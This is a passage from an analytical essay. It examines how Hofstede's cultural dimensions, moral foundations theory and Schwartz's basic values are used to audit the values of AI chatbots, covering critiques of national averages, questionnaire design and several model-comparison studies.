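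The masculinity dimension complicates that reading. Hofstede associates feminine countries, such as his own Netherlands, with compromise, and masculine ones, such as the United States and Britain, with fighting things out. This puts the Dutch and Scandinavians at the flattering end of the scale and the Americans at the other. *The absence of women's voices in Hofstede's Cultural Consequences* objects that he took well-educated, middle-class men at one company as the norm for whole nations, even on a dimension about gender. The Culture Factor, a consultancy whose *Country comparison tool* uses his model, now calls the dimension "Motivation towards Achievement and Success". The new name makes the masculine end of the scale sound like the better one, because many people would want their country to be more motivated to succeed, while few would want it to be more masculine in Hofstede's sense.

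Hofstede replied to Ailon in the same journal with *Who's the fairest of them all?* (2009). His earlier paper *Dimensions do not exist* (2002) had argued that culture, values and dimensions are constructs, which researchers should keep only as long as they help to explain and predict behaviour. That is a good answer to the complaint that power distance isn't real, but a weaker one to Ailon's criticism, because a dimension can predict behaviour very well and still have a name or an explanation that presents one end as better.

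### McSweeney's case against national culture

In 2002 Hofstede replied to Brendan McSweeney, a management scholar who had called his work "a triumph of faith". McSweeney, in *Fashion founded on a flaw* (2013), argues that the people of a country differ too much, and too many other things influence them, for a national average to describe them or explain what they do. By Hofstede's own calculation, nationality accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in individuals' answers. A later review of research on individualism put the figure for that trait at 1.2%. McSweeney adds that the questionnaires didn't record behaviour, so they can't show that national values cause it.

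To show how small 4.2% is, suppose two countries have equally large samples and the answers in each follow a bell curve. A randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring country would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other country only about 62% of the time.

In McSweeney's best example of the practical harm, a chairman of DaimlerChrysler decided against appointing a Japanese manager to run a plant in India because "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" supposedly didn't go together. The manager was a Buddhist with an American MBA, and most of the plant's workers were Muslims.

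Hofstede conceded that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but thought them usually the only ones available and "better than nothing". He was more annoyed that McSweeney had ignored his evidence from outside IBM. While teaching at a Swiss business school in the early 1970s, he gave some of the same questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries, none of them connected with IBM. Everyone answered in English, yet the main differences between countries reappeared, so translation could not have produced them. By 2001 he had counted more than 400 significant correlations between his scores and other data, such as national income. He admitted that repeat studies usually confirm most of the dimensions but not always the same ones.

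Hofstede and McSweeney can both be right about the numbers. A difference between two national averages can be reliable even if it predicts little about two individuals, because individual variation largely cancels out in a big sample. National differences may therefore be real despite McSweeney's point about individuals, but Hofstede's correlations don't show that a country's score describes the people who live there.

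Hofstede said that the dimensions must be validated by their predictions. *Claiming Too Much, Delivering Too Little* (McSweeney, Brown and Iliopoulou, 2016) tested his repeated claim that masculine countries fight out industrial disputes while feminine countries negotiate. Hofstede had named six countries as examples, and the paper compared his ranking of them with the number of working days lost to disputes each year per 1,000 employees.

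| Country | Hofstede's label | Predicted rank for conflict | Days lost, 1996–2000 | Days lost, 2001–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Masculine | 1 | 91 | 30 |
| Great Britain | Masculine | 2 | 21 | 26 |
| United States | Masculine | 3 | 61 | 13 |
| Denmark | Feminine | 4 | 296 | 36 |
| Netherlands | Feminine | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Sweden | Feminine | 6 | 9 | 34 |

Only one of the 12 ranks was correct, the American one in the first period. A random order would have got two right on average. A looser prediction, that the three masculine countries would lose more days than the three feminine ones, held in only one of the ten years.

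This is a bad result for Hofstede, though six countries are not many, and in the first period only Denmark contradicts the looser prediction. Lost days are also an imperfect measure of conflict. Hofstede counted American managers' efforts to avoid unions as part of the conflict, and workers without a union seldom strike. But he chose the examples himself, including Denmark.

### When countries and individuals differ

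McSweeney's more general charge is that people who use national scores commit the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of groups is also true of their members. ("Ecological" here means "about groups".) Suppose we measure income and support for obedience in three countries, on scales from 0 to 100, and divide each population into a poorer and a richer half.

| Country | Poorer half: income, obedience | Richer half: income, obedience | National average: income, obedience |
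|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 70 | 20, 80 | 15, 75 |
| B | 30, 50 | 40, 60 | 35, 55 |
| C | 50, 30 | 60, 40 | 55, 35 |

Within every country, the richer half supports obedience more than the poorer half, although average support is lower in richer countries. Anyone who used only the last column to guess the views of a rich person in A would guess in the wrong direction.

A correlation across groups can have the opposite sign from the correlation across individuals. McSweeney cites a 1950 study by the sociologist William Robinson, who found that people born abroad were slightly more likely to be illiterate than people born in the United States (a correlation of 0.12), but that states with more foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy (−0.53). This can happen if immigrants settle mainly in states where the locals read well. A group can also have a trait that none of its members has.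 For example, a hung jury is indecisive because its members are very decisive and disagree.

Hofstede warned against the fallacy. *Dimensionalizing Cultures* cautions readers not to confuse national dimensions with differences between individuals, and in a passage that McSweeney quotes, Hofstede and his collaborator Michael Minkov call the dimensions "meaningless as descriptors of individuals". McSweeney replies that Hofstede often ignored his own warning, and that managers would have been much less interested in the scores if they hadn't thought the scores described individuals.

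### Asking a chatbot to be an average person

Auditors who use Hofstede's questionnaire tend to ask a model to play an individual. Sukiennik and colleagues told ten models, "Your role is an average person from {country}", for each of 20 countries. The models, five American and five Chinese, included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 and are now out of date. Each model answered the 24 questions three times for every country in each of 20 languages. The team then applied Hofstede's formula, rescaled the results to 0–100 and compared them with published country scores, which they called the "ground truth".

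A population can average 2.6 on a question, but the models had to pick one whole number each time. With the weights in the earlier example, answering 3 instead of 2.6 would add 14 points to the score. This rounding error comes from using one imaginary person in place of a sample, and averaging over ten models only partly smooths it out.

The models gave fairly similar answers for all the countries, near the middle of nearly every dimension. India therefore seemed to be the country they portrayed best, but only because its published scores are close to the average of the 20. To correct for this, the team calculated what they call a deviation ratio:

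deviation ratio = (country's distance from the 20-country average) ÷ (models' distance from the country)

A ratio of 1 means the models did no better than if they had given the 20-country average. The United States had by far the highest ratio, at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. Japan, India and Spain were barely above 1. The other 15 countries were below 1, with Bangladesh last at 0.59. By this measure, naming the country produced worse answers for those 15 than using the average would have.

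The ratio also favours countries far from the average. If the models miss a country by 10 points and it is 20 points from the average, the ratio is 2. If they miss another by only 5 points but it is 5 points from the average, the ratio is 1.

The baseline scores can also change. The team took most scores from Hofstede's website and filled gaps with scores from The Culture Factor's. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the American score for individualism fell sharply because the company adopted a revised index from a study of 56 countries. Such a revision can alter how well a model seems to represent a country even when the country's values have not changed, and anyone who takes scores from both websites risks mixing two versions of the scale.

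In the study, both American and Chinese models matched the United States better than China. The team concluded that there was no reason to worry about Chinese models imposing "misaligned cultural values on users", since these models align very well with American culture. That may reassure American users, but a user in Bangladesh has no reason to be reassured, and neither does an American whose values are far from the national average.

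### Separating nationality from everything else

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* avoids the imaginary average person by comparing models with real individuals. The researchers put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without assigning them a nationality. They asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. They then compared these answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, interviewed in 2023 and 2024. For each question, the agreement between a person and a model is

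agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of possible answers

and a person's alignment score is the average over all the questions that every model answered.

Swedes had the highest scores and Bulgarians the lowest, a gap of about 0.09, which was larger than the gap for any other characteristic. Protestants and Muslims, the religious groups furthest apart, differed by 0.051, and people who felt most and least comfortable with their household income differed by 0.0385. Men and women differed by only about 0.01. People with more education and money generally agreed more with the models, although people who lived on farms or in the countryside also agreed more than city dwellers did.

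The differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted the samples so that every country had roughly the same mix of 15 characteristics, including age, education, income and religion. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. This suggests that the larger share of educated and well-off people in Sweden doesn't fully explain why Swedes agree with the models.

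Country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variance in each person's alignment score, at least about as much as all 15 characteristics explained together. Country and characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, depending on the model, so more than half of the variance remained even among people who shared a country, religion, income bracket and the other characteristics.

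These shares are much larger than McSweeney's 4.2% and 1.2%, but they concern how closely a person agrees with a chatbot, not how individualist the person is. Each alignment score also averages dozens of answers, which removes much of the randomness in any single answer. The full set of questions covers gay couples' right to adopt, European unification and trust in the United Nations, and national politics and media probably have a strong influence on those answers. When the researchers used only the survey's 21 questions on Schwartz's basic values, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. How important nationality appears therefore depends partly on what an auditor decides to count as a value.

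### What a national average endorses

An auditor who treats a model's distance from a national average as a failure to serve that nation assumes that people are best served as typical citizens. Suppose 90% of a country's people answer 9 on a ten-point question and 10% answer 1. A model that answers 8.2, the national average, gets a perfect score, although it is 0.8 points from the majority and 7.2 from the minority. A group's weight in the average depends on its share of the population, so moving a border can change how much someone's opinion counts. If the same minority makes up 60% of the country next door, its members there largely determine which answer auditors call aligned.

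In the European results, Muslims had the lowest scores of any social group, and social characteristics seemed to matter in much the same way across countries. Muslims in Sweden therefore probably agree with the models less than other Swedes do. An audit by country would still count them among the best-served people in Europe, because Sweden has the highest national average.

Even giving people equal weight leaves open how much each country should count. The researchers weighted people within each country to make the samples representative, but chose not to weight countries by population, because the largest would have dominated the results. That choice is reasonable for a study of how countries differ, but it means that someone from a small country can count for more in the European average than someone from a large one.

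There are still fairly strong reasons to use national samples. Survey organisations know how to draw a representative sample of a country's residents, and nobody has a comparable sample of, say, the world's rural Catholics. People in one country also share laws, schools and news. Welzel and other researchers who defend nations as cultural units argue that nationality affects values more than demographic differences within countries or religions that cross borders. Others, including Schwartz, find that values vary much more within countries than between them. The European study gives some support to both views, and its reweighting makes it hard to explain national differences as merely differences in income or education.

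This defence works better for the European Social Survey than for Hofstede's original scores, which came from the staff of one company and were never meant to represent whole populations. It also justifies including nationality but not leaving out everything else. Large surveys usually record respondents' country, age, religion, education and income, so an auditor who has the individual answers can report which groups within a country give answers furthest from the model's. Those differences alone don't show whether the model should move closer to any of the groups.

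## Moral foundations theory and what counts as moral

An auditor who uses moral foundations theory can profile each person instead of treating a nation as a single respondent. But someone still has to decide which concerns belong in the profile, which in this theory means deciding what counts as moral.

### How five concerns made the list

Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology, thought children everywhere progress towards one ideal, justice. In his scheme, respect for authority and loyalty to a group belonged to a stage that people should outgrow. The anthropologist Richard Shweder, who did research in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, objected that this described the morality of secular Westerners. He argued that people elsewhere also think about right and wrong in terms of community duty, sanctity and sin.

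Jonathan Haidt had worked with Shweder. In 2004 he and Craig Joseph looked for concerns that turn up in moral codes around the world and that evolutionary theorists could already explain, and they settled on five. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) traces each of them to a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly.

| Foundation | Ancestral problem | What triggers it today | Gaps in the evidence for innateness (2013) |
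|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | Baby seals, cartoon characters | None listed |
| Fairness | Gaining from partnerships | Infidelity, broken vending machines | Disputed in other primates |
| Loyalty | Forming coalitions | Sports teams, nations | None listed |
| Authority | Getting on within hierarchies | Bosses, respected professionals | Not shown in infants |
| Purity | Avoiding disease | Immigration, "deviant sexuality" | Not shown in infants or other primates |

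Moral foundations theorists use "innate" in a fairly modest sense, comparing the mind at birth to the first draft of a book, which experience then revises. In one experiment they cite, young monkeys with no fear of snakes learned to fear a plastic one after watching a single video of a frightened monkey, but a similar video did not teach them to fear flowers. Children may likewise learn some moral rules more easily than others. A girl who grows up bowing to her elders in a traditional Hindu household will come to show deference automatically, while a girl in a secular American household starts with the same capacity but may never develop it.

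Some critics had called the list arbitrary, so Graham and colleagues set out five criteria for a foundation. People must commonly condemn others for violating it, even when they aren't affected themselves. Their reactions must be quick and emotional. The concern must be widespread across cultures, though not necessarily universal. There must be some evidence that it is innate, such as its appearance in infants or other primates. Finally, there must be an evolutionary account of how it helped those who had it. A new foundation must also be distinct from those already on the list. The evidence for innateness is weakest for purity, and a new candidate with equally weak evidence would probably have had difficulty qualifying.

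The philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland argued in 2011 that claims of innateness are hand-waving unless they fit the evidence from genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology. Haidt and Joseph answered with a more detailed account of the mental mechanisms involved. In their 2013 chapter, Graham and colleagues added that nobody had yet found genes that explained even 5% of the variation in people's height, so requiring genes for loyalty would rule out every claim of innateness in psychology. Geneticists can now explain much more of the variation in height, but it still seems unreasonable to require specific genes. The request for developmental evidence is harder to dismiss, and Graham and colleagues accept it.

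A concern can meet the criteria for a foundation and still be left out, because the researchers also choose by usefulness. They compare their task to deciding which objects orbiting the sun to call planets, and they want the concerns that best explain moral thought and disagreement. That is a sensible aim for a psychologist, but it leaves out some things an auditor might care about more. When the team asked people what they felt guilty about, dishonesty came up most often, yet honesty remained only a candidate foundation. An audit based on the five foundations can therefore leave out honesty, which is probably one of the first things most people want from a chatbot.

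Oliver Scott Curry, who studies the evolution of morality, derives a different list from problems of cooperation. It has seven kinds of moral behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. It has no separate category for purity. Haidt's team had already paid the anthropologist Polly Wiessner $500 for proposing ownership as a foundation, but did not add it. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024) says moral foundations theory can still be criticised for failing to define the moral domain, and considers the revised version alongside Curry's theory. A chatbot that strongly condemned theft would get credit for this on Curry's list, but Haidt's has no separate score for it.

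### What the questionnaire counts

The original questionnaire has 30 scored questions, six for each foundation. In half of them, people rate how relevant a consideration is to deciding whether something is right or wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other half, they rate how much they agree with statements, such as that people shouldn't do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. Answers run from 0 to 5, and a person's score on a foundation is the average of their six answers for it. Two more questions are used to identify people who aren't paying attention.

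The theory is best known for its results on politics. Among 80,322 Americans who took the questionnaire online, conservatism correlated at −0.35 with care and −0.44 with fairness, but at 0.47 with loyalty, 0.56 with authority and 0.58 with purity. Liberals and conservatives both rated care and fairness highly, but conservatives also gave considerable weight to the other three. Researchers call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and the other three the binding foundations, because they hold groups together.

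The choice of statements also affects what counts within each foundation. In the current version of the questionnaire, three of the six loyalty statements are about loyalty to one's country, and none is about loyalty to a trade union or a friend. A worker who would never cross a picket line could therefore score low on loyalty. Three of the six purity statements are about sex, and someone who thinks polluting a river is a desecration can't express this anywhere in the questionnaire. These choices probably exaggerate how little liberals care about loyalty and purity. They are unlikely to explain the whole difference between liberals and conservatives, because researchers found a similar pattern in the words of liberal and conservative sermons and in interviews about people's lives.

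### Splitting fairness in two

In 2013 Graham and colleagues rejected a separate foundation for equality. They thought equal shares were a special case of proportional ones, since people who contribute equally should receive equally. But one of those colleagues, Ravi Iyer, had pointed out in 2009 that their fairness questions were mostly about equality.

Ten years later, the theory's founders replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality (reward according to merit or contribution), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023). WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a description of the people psychologists usually study. The team wrote 116 statements and reduced them to 36 over several rounds, using both statistics and discussion. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5. Across 19 countries,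 scores on equality and proportionality correlated at only 0.21 on average, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

Suppose a shopkeeper answers the twelve new questions on equality and proportionality. She averages 1.5 on the six equality statements, such as that the world would be better if everyone earned the same, and 4.5 on the six proportionality statements, such as that people who work harder should end up with more money. If we treat all twelve as one fairness foundation, her score is 3.0. Her other scores are 4.0 for care, 3.2 for loyalty, 3.2 for authority and 2.6 for purity.

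In the team's American sample, equality grouped with care, while proportionality grouped with the binding foundations. The table applies that grouping to her answers.

| Average | One fairness foundation | Equality and proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Individualizing | (4.0 + 3.0) ÷ 2 = 3.50 | (4.0 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 2.75 |
| Binding | (3.2 + 3.2 + 2.6) ÷ 3 = 3.00 | (3.2 + 3.2 + 2.6 + 4.5) ÷ 4 = 3.38 |

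With one fairness score, the shopkeeper leans towards the individualizing side. With two, she leans towards the binding side, although she hasn't changed an answer. Her neighbour, who gives the opposite answers on equality and merit, also gets 3.0 on the single foundation, so an auditor would report that a chatbot was equally close to both of them on fairness. (The real questions in the older version were different, and since they leaned towards equality, her old score would probably have been below 3.0.)

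The split also changes the best-known finding about politics. In the new questionnaire, care and equality predict left-wing views, and proportionality predicts right-wing ones. Liberals and conservatives have different ideas of what is fair, so it is too simple to say that liberals care more about fairness.

Auditors don't always notice which list of foundations they are using. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave the revised questionnaire to open models from three families and asked them to answer as people from 19 countries. The models often gave much the same answers whatever the country. Münker describes the six foundations as including fairness and liberty, but the questionnaire measures equality and proportionality instead. A reader relying on that description could mistake a model's opinion of equal incomes for an opinion about freedom.

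### Comparing profiles across countries

Atari and colleagues report that Iurino and Saucier tested a 20-question version of the original questionnaire in 27 countries and concluded that it lacked the measurement invariance needed for meaningful comparisons. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*, using data from 30 societies sorted into just two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD. Both results could be right, because two large groups can look alike on average even if the countries inside them differ.

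The revised questionnaire does better. Atari and colleagues used a method that allows up to 25% of the estimates for a foundation to be inconsistent across countries. Five of the six foundations met that limit, though loyalty only just did, at 24.6%. Purity failed, with 39.5% of its intercepts inconsistent. Purity was also the foundation most strongly related to a country's cultural distance from the United States. An auditor is therefore most likely to find a large cultural difference on purity, where national averages are also the least safe to compare.

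The division into individualizing and binding foundations doesn't hold everywhere either. In 16 of the 19 countries, all six foundations formed a single group. Care and equality stood apart from the rest only in Ireland and New Zealand, roughly as they do in the United States. In Peru, equality grouped with purity.

### Whether a narrow morality is a worse one

Haidt and his colleagues often say that liberals, or educated Westerners generally, have a narrower moral domain than other people. It is easy to hear this as a criticism, by an argument like this:

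1. People in many societies treat disloyalty, disobedience and impurity as moral wrongs.
2. Loyalty, authority and purity are therefore part of morality as people practise it.
3. Educated Western liberals rely mainly on care and fairness.
4. Their morality is therefore narrow.

If "narrow" only means drawing on fewer of the foundations, it follows that liberals have a narrower morality. But calling a view narrow usually implies criticism. To conclude that liberals are missing something they ought to have, we also have to assume that a morality is better if it gives weight to more of the things people treat as moral, and no survey can establish that.

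The premise is also hard to believe in particular cases. Atari and colleagues recall Shweder's finding that Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Few outsiders would conclude that their own morality is defective because it lacks such a rule. An innate concern is not necessarily a good one either. Graham and colleagues suggest that children probably learn revenge much more easily than love of their enemies, and nobody takes this as a point in favour of revenge. They also mention that Nazi Germany turned compassion into the vice of "softness". This was wrong because compassion was lost, and adding another foundation would not have made up for it.

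Kohlberg's side also relies on an unstated premise. Elliot Turiel, another developmental psychologist, counted rules about justice, rights and welfare as moral and most others as social conventions. But even if every society cares about harm and fairness, other concerns could still be moral. An auditor who leaves out loyalty, authority and purity because they are "only conventions" has therefore also made a value judgement.

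The psychologist John Jost objected in 2009 that calling these three concerns moral could legitimise anything from blind obedience to racism. Graham and colleagues accept that some of their earlier writings blurred the line between description and endorsement, and say they intend the theory to be purely descriptive. They mostly keep to this, but in the same chapter they approvingly cite Shweder's remark that each culture is expert in some aspects of human flourishing, which comes close to supplying the missing premise.

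Haidt also draws normative conclusions, which he argues for separately. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), he argues that loyalty, authority and sanctity help communities sustain trust and cooperation, and that liberal reformers often damage these without noticing. For laws and public policy in diverse Western democracies, however, he favours a form of utilitarianism, which judges policies by their effects on overall welfare and takes account of people's need for order and belonging. His reasoning is a better argument for the binding foundations than an appeal to breadth, because it explains what they are good for. But it supports them only where they do that good, so it gives no general reason to want higher scores.

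### Authoritarianism and harm

In 2014 Jost, Matthew Kugler and Sharareh Noorbaloochi took the objection further. They found that authoritarianism statistically accounted for conservatives' higher scores on the binding foundations, and that liberals' lower social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups to rank above others) accounted for their higher scores on care and fairness. People who scored high on the binding foundations were also more hostile to other groups and more willing to support discrimination. The researchers questioned whether psychologists should call such preferences moral.

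Both sides accept the correlation. The questionnaire's creators reported that authority scores rise with right-wing authoritarianism, and Atari and colleagues cite this as evidence that the questionnaire is valid. But questionnaires on authoritarianism also ask about obedience and tradition, so it is unclear whether authoritarianism explains the authority scores or the reverse. Kugler and colleagues' conclusion also depends on the value judgement that a concern associated with hostility shouldn't be called "moral". We still count equality as a moral concern even though revolutionaries have killed people in its name.

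Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray deny that there are several moral foundations. On their theory, people judge an act wrong when they perceive that it harms someone, even if it looks harmless to others. A believer who condemns the desecration of a holy book may expect harm to follow in this world or the next. Graham and colleagues had objected that an earlier version of this theory stretched "harm" to cover whatever people think is bad. They argued that it couldn't explain why a disgusting smell makes people's moral judgements harsher, or why intent matters much less to people when they judge incest than when they judge assault.

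*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) brought evidence from AI into this dispute. Yu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of 14 models as they read short descriptions of wrongdoing, and calculated a direction for each foundation from the difference between the activity on its examples and on the others. The directions were clearly separable and helped to sort Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. Yu and colleagues count this as support for several foundations over a single one. This support seems weak, because people write about incest and tax fraud in different words even if they condemn both as harmful, so a model that learns from their writing would separate the two anyway.

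If Schein and Gray are right, an auditor should read a low purity score differently. A chatbot and a devout user might agree that harming people is wrong but disagree about whether blasphemy harms anyone. Their dispute would then be more about facts or religion than about values.

### Two audits

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to judge 116 short scenarios, each of which breaks a rule from one foundation or a mere social norm. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, which are now out of date. They rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample and calculated, for each foundation,

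gap = average of (model's rating − average American rating).

The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as Americans did. On average, they were harsher than Americans about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and milder about violations of loyalty, authority and purity, with the largest gap on loyalty. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average.

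In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) put 90 similar scenarios to six chatbots, which rated unfair acts worst (2.86) and disloyal acts least bad (1.50). Without human ratings, this could mean only that the disloyal acts were less serious. In Kirgis's study, Americans had judged the same acts, so comparing the two sets of judgements cancels out the difference in severity.

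Kirgis's language becomes more evaluative as the paper goes on. Kirgis reports lower ratings in the results section, says in the discussion that most models "undervalue" conservative foundations relative to the baseline, and calls the growing distance "(possibly) concerning" in the conclusion. A rating can be lower than the American average without being too low. Kirgis recognises the problem and ends by asking whether matching a human baseline should be the goal.

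*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compared six open models with 1,282 Norwegians on a Norwegian translation of the original questionnaire, which scores each foundation from 6 to 36. Only three models passed the attention check, and one of those, Qwen3-8B, failed it when the answer scale was reversed. Averaged over both directions of the scale, Google's Gemma 4 scored 33.0 on care and 33.3 on fairness, compared with Norwegian averages of 26.7 and 27.0, but it was close to the Norwegian averages on the three binding foundations. Qwen3-14B scored 26.7 on purity, compared with the Norwegians' 20.0. The pattern that Kirgis found in American comparisons therefore doesn't appear in every model and country.

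To measure overall similarity, the researchers used the squared Mahalanobis distance. If x is the model's five scores, μ the Norwegian averages and Σ the matrix that records how Norwegians' scores vary and go together, then

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The d² measure gives less weight to differences that are common among Norwegians. When the researchers told the models to answer as an adult Norwegian, d² fell from 3.65 to 2.05 for Gemma 4 (44%) and from 6.26 to 2.37 for Qwen3-14B (62%). For Qwen3-8B, using only the scale's usual direction, it fell from 11.59 to 2.69 (77%). The instruction also described this Norwegian's moral outlook as moderate and typical of the country, which may explain some of the improvement.

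It is less clear that the models needed to improve. With five scores, the squared distance between a Norwegian and the Norwegian average must itself average about 5. Gemma 4 was therefore closer to the centre than a typical Norwegian even before anyone told it to act as one. After that instruction, it was closer than about five in six Norwegians, if the scores follow a bell curve. A developer who kept reducing the distance would be trying to make the model more typical than all but a few Norwegians.

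### Raising a low score or leaving it alone

Suppose a developer trains a model until it rates disloyalty and disobedience as severely as the average American does. In two of Kirgis's scenarios, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year, and a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders. The model would probably have to rate both acts more harshly. The developer would be endorsing average American opinion about such acts as the right standard for everyone who uses the model. The fact that Americans hold these opinions isn't enough to justify that standard, for the same reason that a morality isn't better just because it is broader.

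Some low scores may also have a good explanation. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies deliberately train their models to value. If that is the reason for the gap, closing it could make a model more sympathetic to people who cover up for their colleagues. Neither the five foundations nor the six in Kirgis's study include honesty, so the audit would record the gain in loyalty but not the loss of honesty.

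Raising one foundation can also disturb the others. Andersen and Dichas tried to make Gemma 4 more loyal by changing its internal activity directly. They took the difference between its activity on a sentence about loyalty and on one about betrayal, and added five times that difference while it answered the questionnaire. These are its scores with the answer scale in its usual direction:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
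|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 4, unchanged | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemma 4, pushed towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |

Authority rose more than loyalty did, and care and fairness fell by nearly eight points each. The method was crude and used only a single pair of sentences, and careful training might do better. But a developer who reported only the loyalty score would miss most of the changes.

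Leaving a low score alone has moral consequences too. A user who believes that children owe their parents obedience may ask a chatbot whether to defy her father, and get advice from a system that gives obedience less weight than most people she knows do. The chatbot's developer may believe that care and fairness deserve more weight. That is a respectable moral position, but the developer needs to defend it to her. If nobody at the company has considered how much weight obedience should get, the weight the model gives it is an accident of training, and she has even less reason to accept it.

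Her complaint might be that the chatbot doesn't understand why obedience matters to her, and harsher ratings wouldn't fix that. Graham and colleagues hoped their theory would help people understand moralities other than their own. A model could explain why a family sees a daughter's defiance as a betrayal without condemning her, or condemn her without understanding the family. Ratings of how wrong an act is can't distinguish between these cases, so an auditor who cares about understanding would have to test for it separately.

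## Schwartz's circle of basic values and its theory of motivation

Shalom Schwartz's theory treats values as motives, meaning goals that people find desirable and that guide their choices at work, at home and elsewhere. It therefore includes the desire for success or pleasure, which someone can feel strongly without thinking that others are wrong not to share it. Moral foundations theory leaves out such desires because it is about what people condemn.

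### Ten values from three requirements

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines each of the ten values by the goal behind it and sorts them into larger groups:

| Value | Goal | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Partly openness, partly self-enhancement |
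| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one | Self-transcendence |
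| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The last row joins the first to form Schwartz's circle. Opposite values conflict because acting on one tends to interfere with acting on the other. Someone busy pursuing success has less time to help a friend, and someone who always wants novelty will not keep up old customs for long. Tradition and conformity are neighbours because both involve submitting to other people's expectations.

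The circular arrangement can be used to predict how values correlate with attitudes and behaviour. If voting for a left-wing party correlates most with universalism and least with security, its correlations with the other values should fall steadily around the circle from universalism to security. Schwartz also expected conformity and tradition to correlate with opposition to gay people's freedom to live as they wish. The answers of more than 35,000 Europeans matched this prediction, and universalism and hedonism correlated with support for that freedom.

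Schwartz derives the values from three requirements of human life. Individuals have to meet their bodily needs, people have to coordinate with one another, and groups have to survive. To pursue these things together, people need words for them, and on Schwartz's account those words are values. He derives conformity from the last two, since people can't get on with each other or hold a group together if nobody restrains their impulses. He derives self-direction from a bodily need for mastery and from the independence that social interaction requires.

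The three requirements do not determine how many values there are. Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky first used them in *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values* (1987) and arrived at eight values, including "enjoyment" and "maturity". By 1992 the list had ten.

Auditors who borrow the theory accept that values are motives, that they trade off in a fixed pattern, and that the list leaves out little of importance. The first assumption excludes ways of behaving, which Milton Rokeach, whose earlier questionnaire was widely used, also counted as values. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, finds neither conceptual nor empirical support for counting them. Honesty therefore appears on his list only as one expression of benevolence, beside helpfulness and loyalty. This means that a person who refuses to lie even to strangers, whatever the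 consequences, has to be classified as someone who cares about those close to them. The classification fits such a person poorly, and it fits a chatbot even less well because most of a chatbot's users are strangers.

However, the definition gives Schwartz a good argument against Inglehart's questions about national goals. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people who counted as materialists changed substantially. Someone who chooses free speech may be tolerant or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Schwartz wants questions about what people find important in their own lives, regardless of the current inflation rate.

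### How centring makes values compete

Schwartz's 21 questions for the European Social Survey are short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be rich, and respondents say how much each person is like them. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends coding the answers so that 6 means "very much like me" and 1 means "not like me at all". Each value's score is the average of the two or three answers for it. To compare people's priorities, researchers then centre the scores:

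centred score = average answer for the value − average of all 21 answers

Suppose a woman's 21 answers average 4.0. A year later she has become ambitious and changes only her two achievement answers, both from 4 to 6. Her average rises to 4.19.

| Value | First average | First centred score | Second average | Second centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 5.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.81 |
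| Stimulation | 3.0 | −1.00 | 3.0 | −1.19 |
| Hedonism | 3.5 | −0.50 | 3.5 | −0.69 |
| Achievement | 4.0 | 0.00 | 6.0 | 1.81 |
| Power | 2.0 | −2.00 | 2.0 | −2.19 |
| Security | 5.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.81 |
| Conformity | 4.0 | 0.00 | 4.0 | −0.19 |
| Tradition | 3.0 | −1.00 | 3.0 | −1.19 |
| Benevolence | 5.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.81 |
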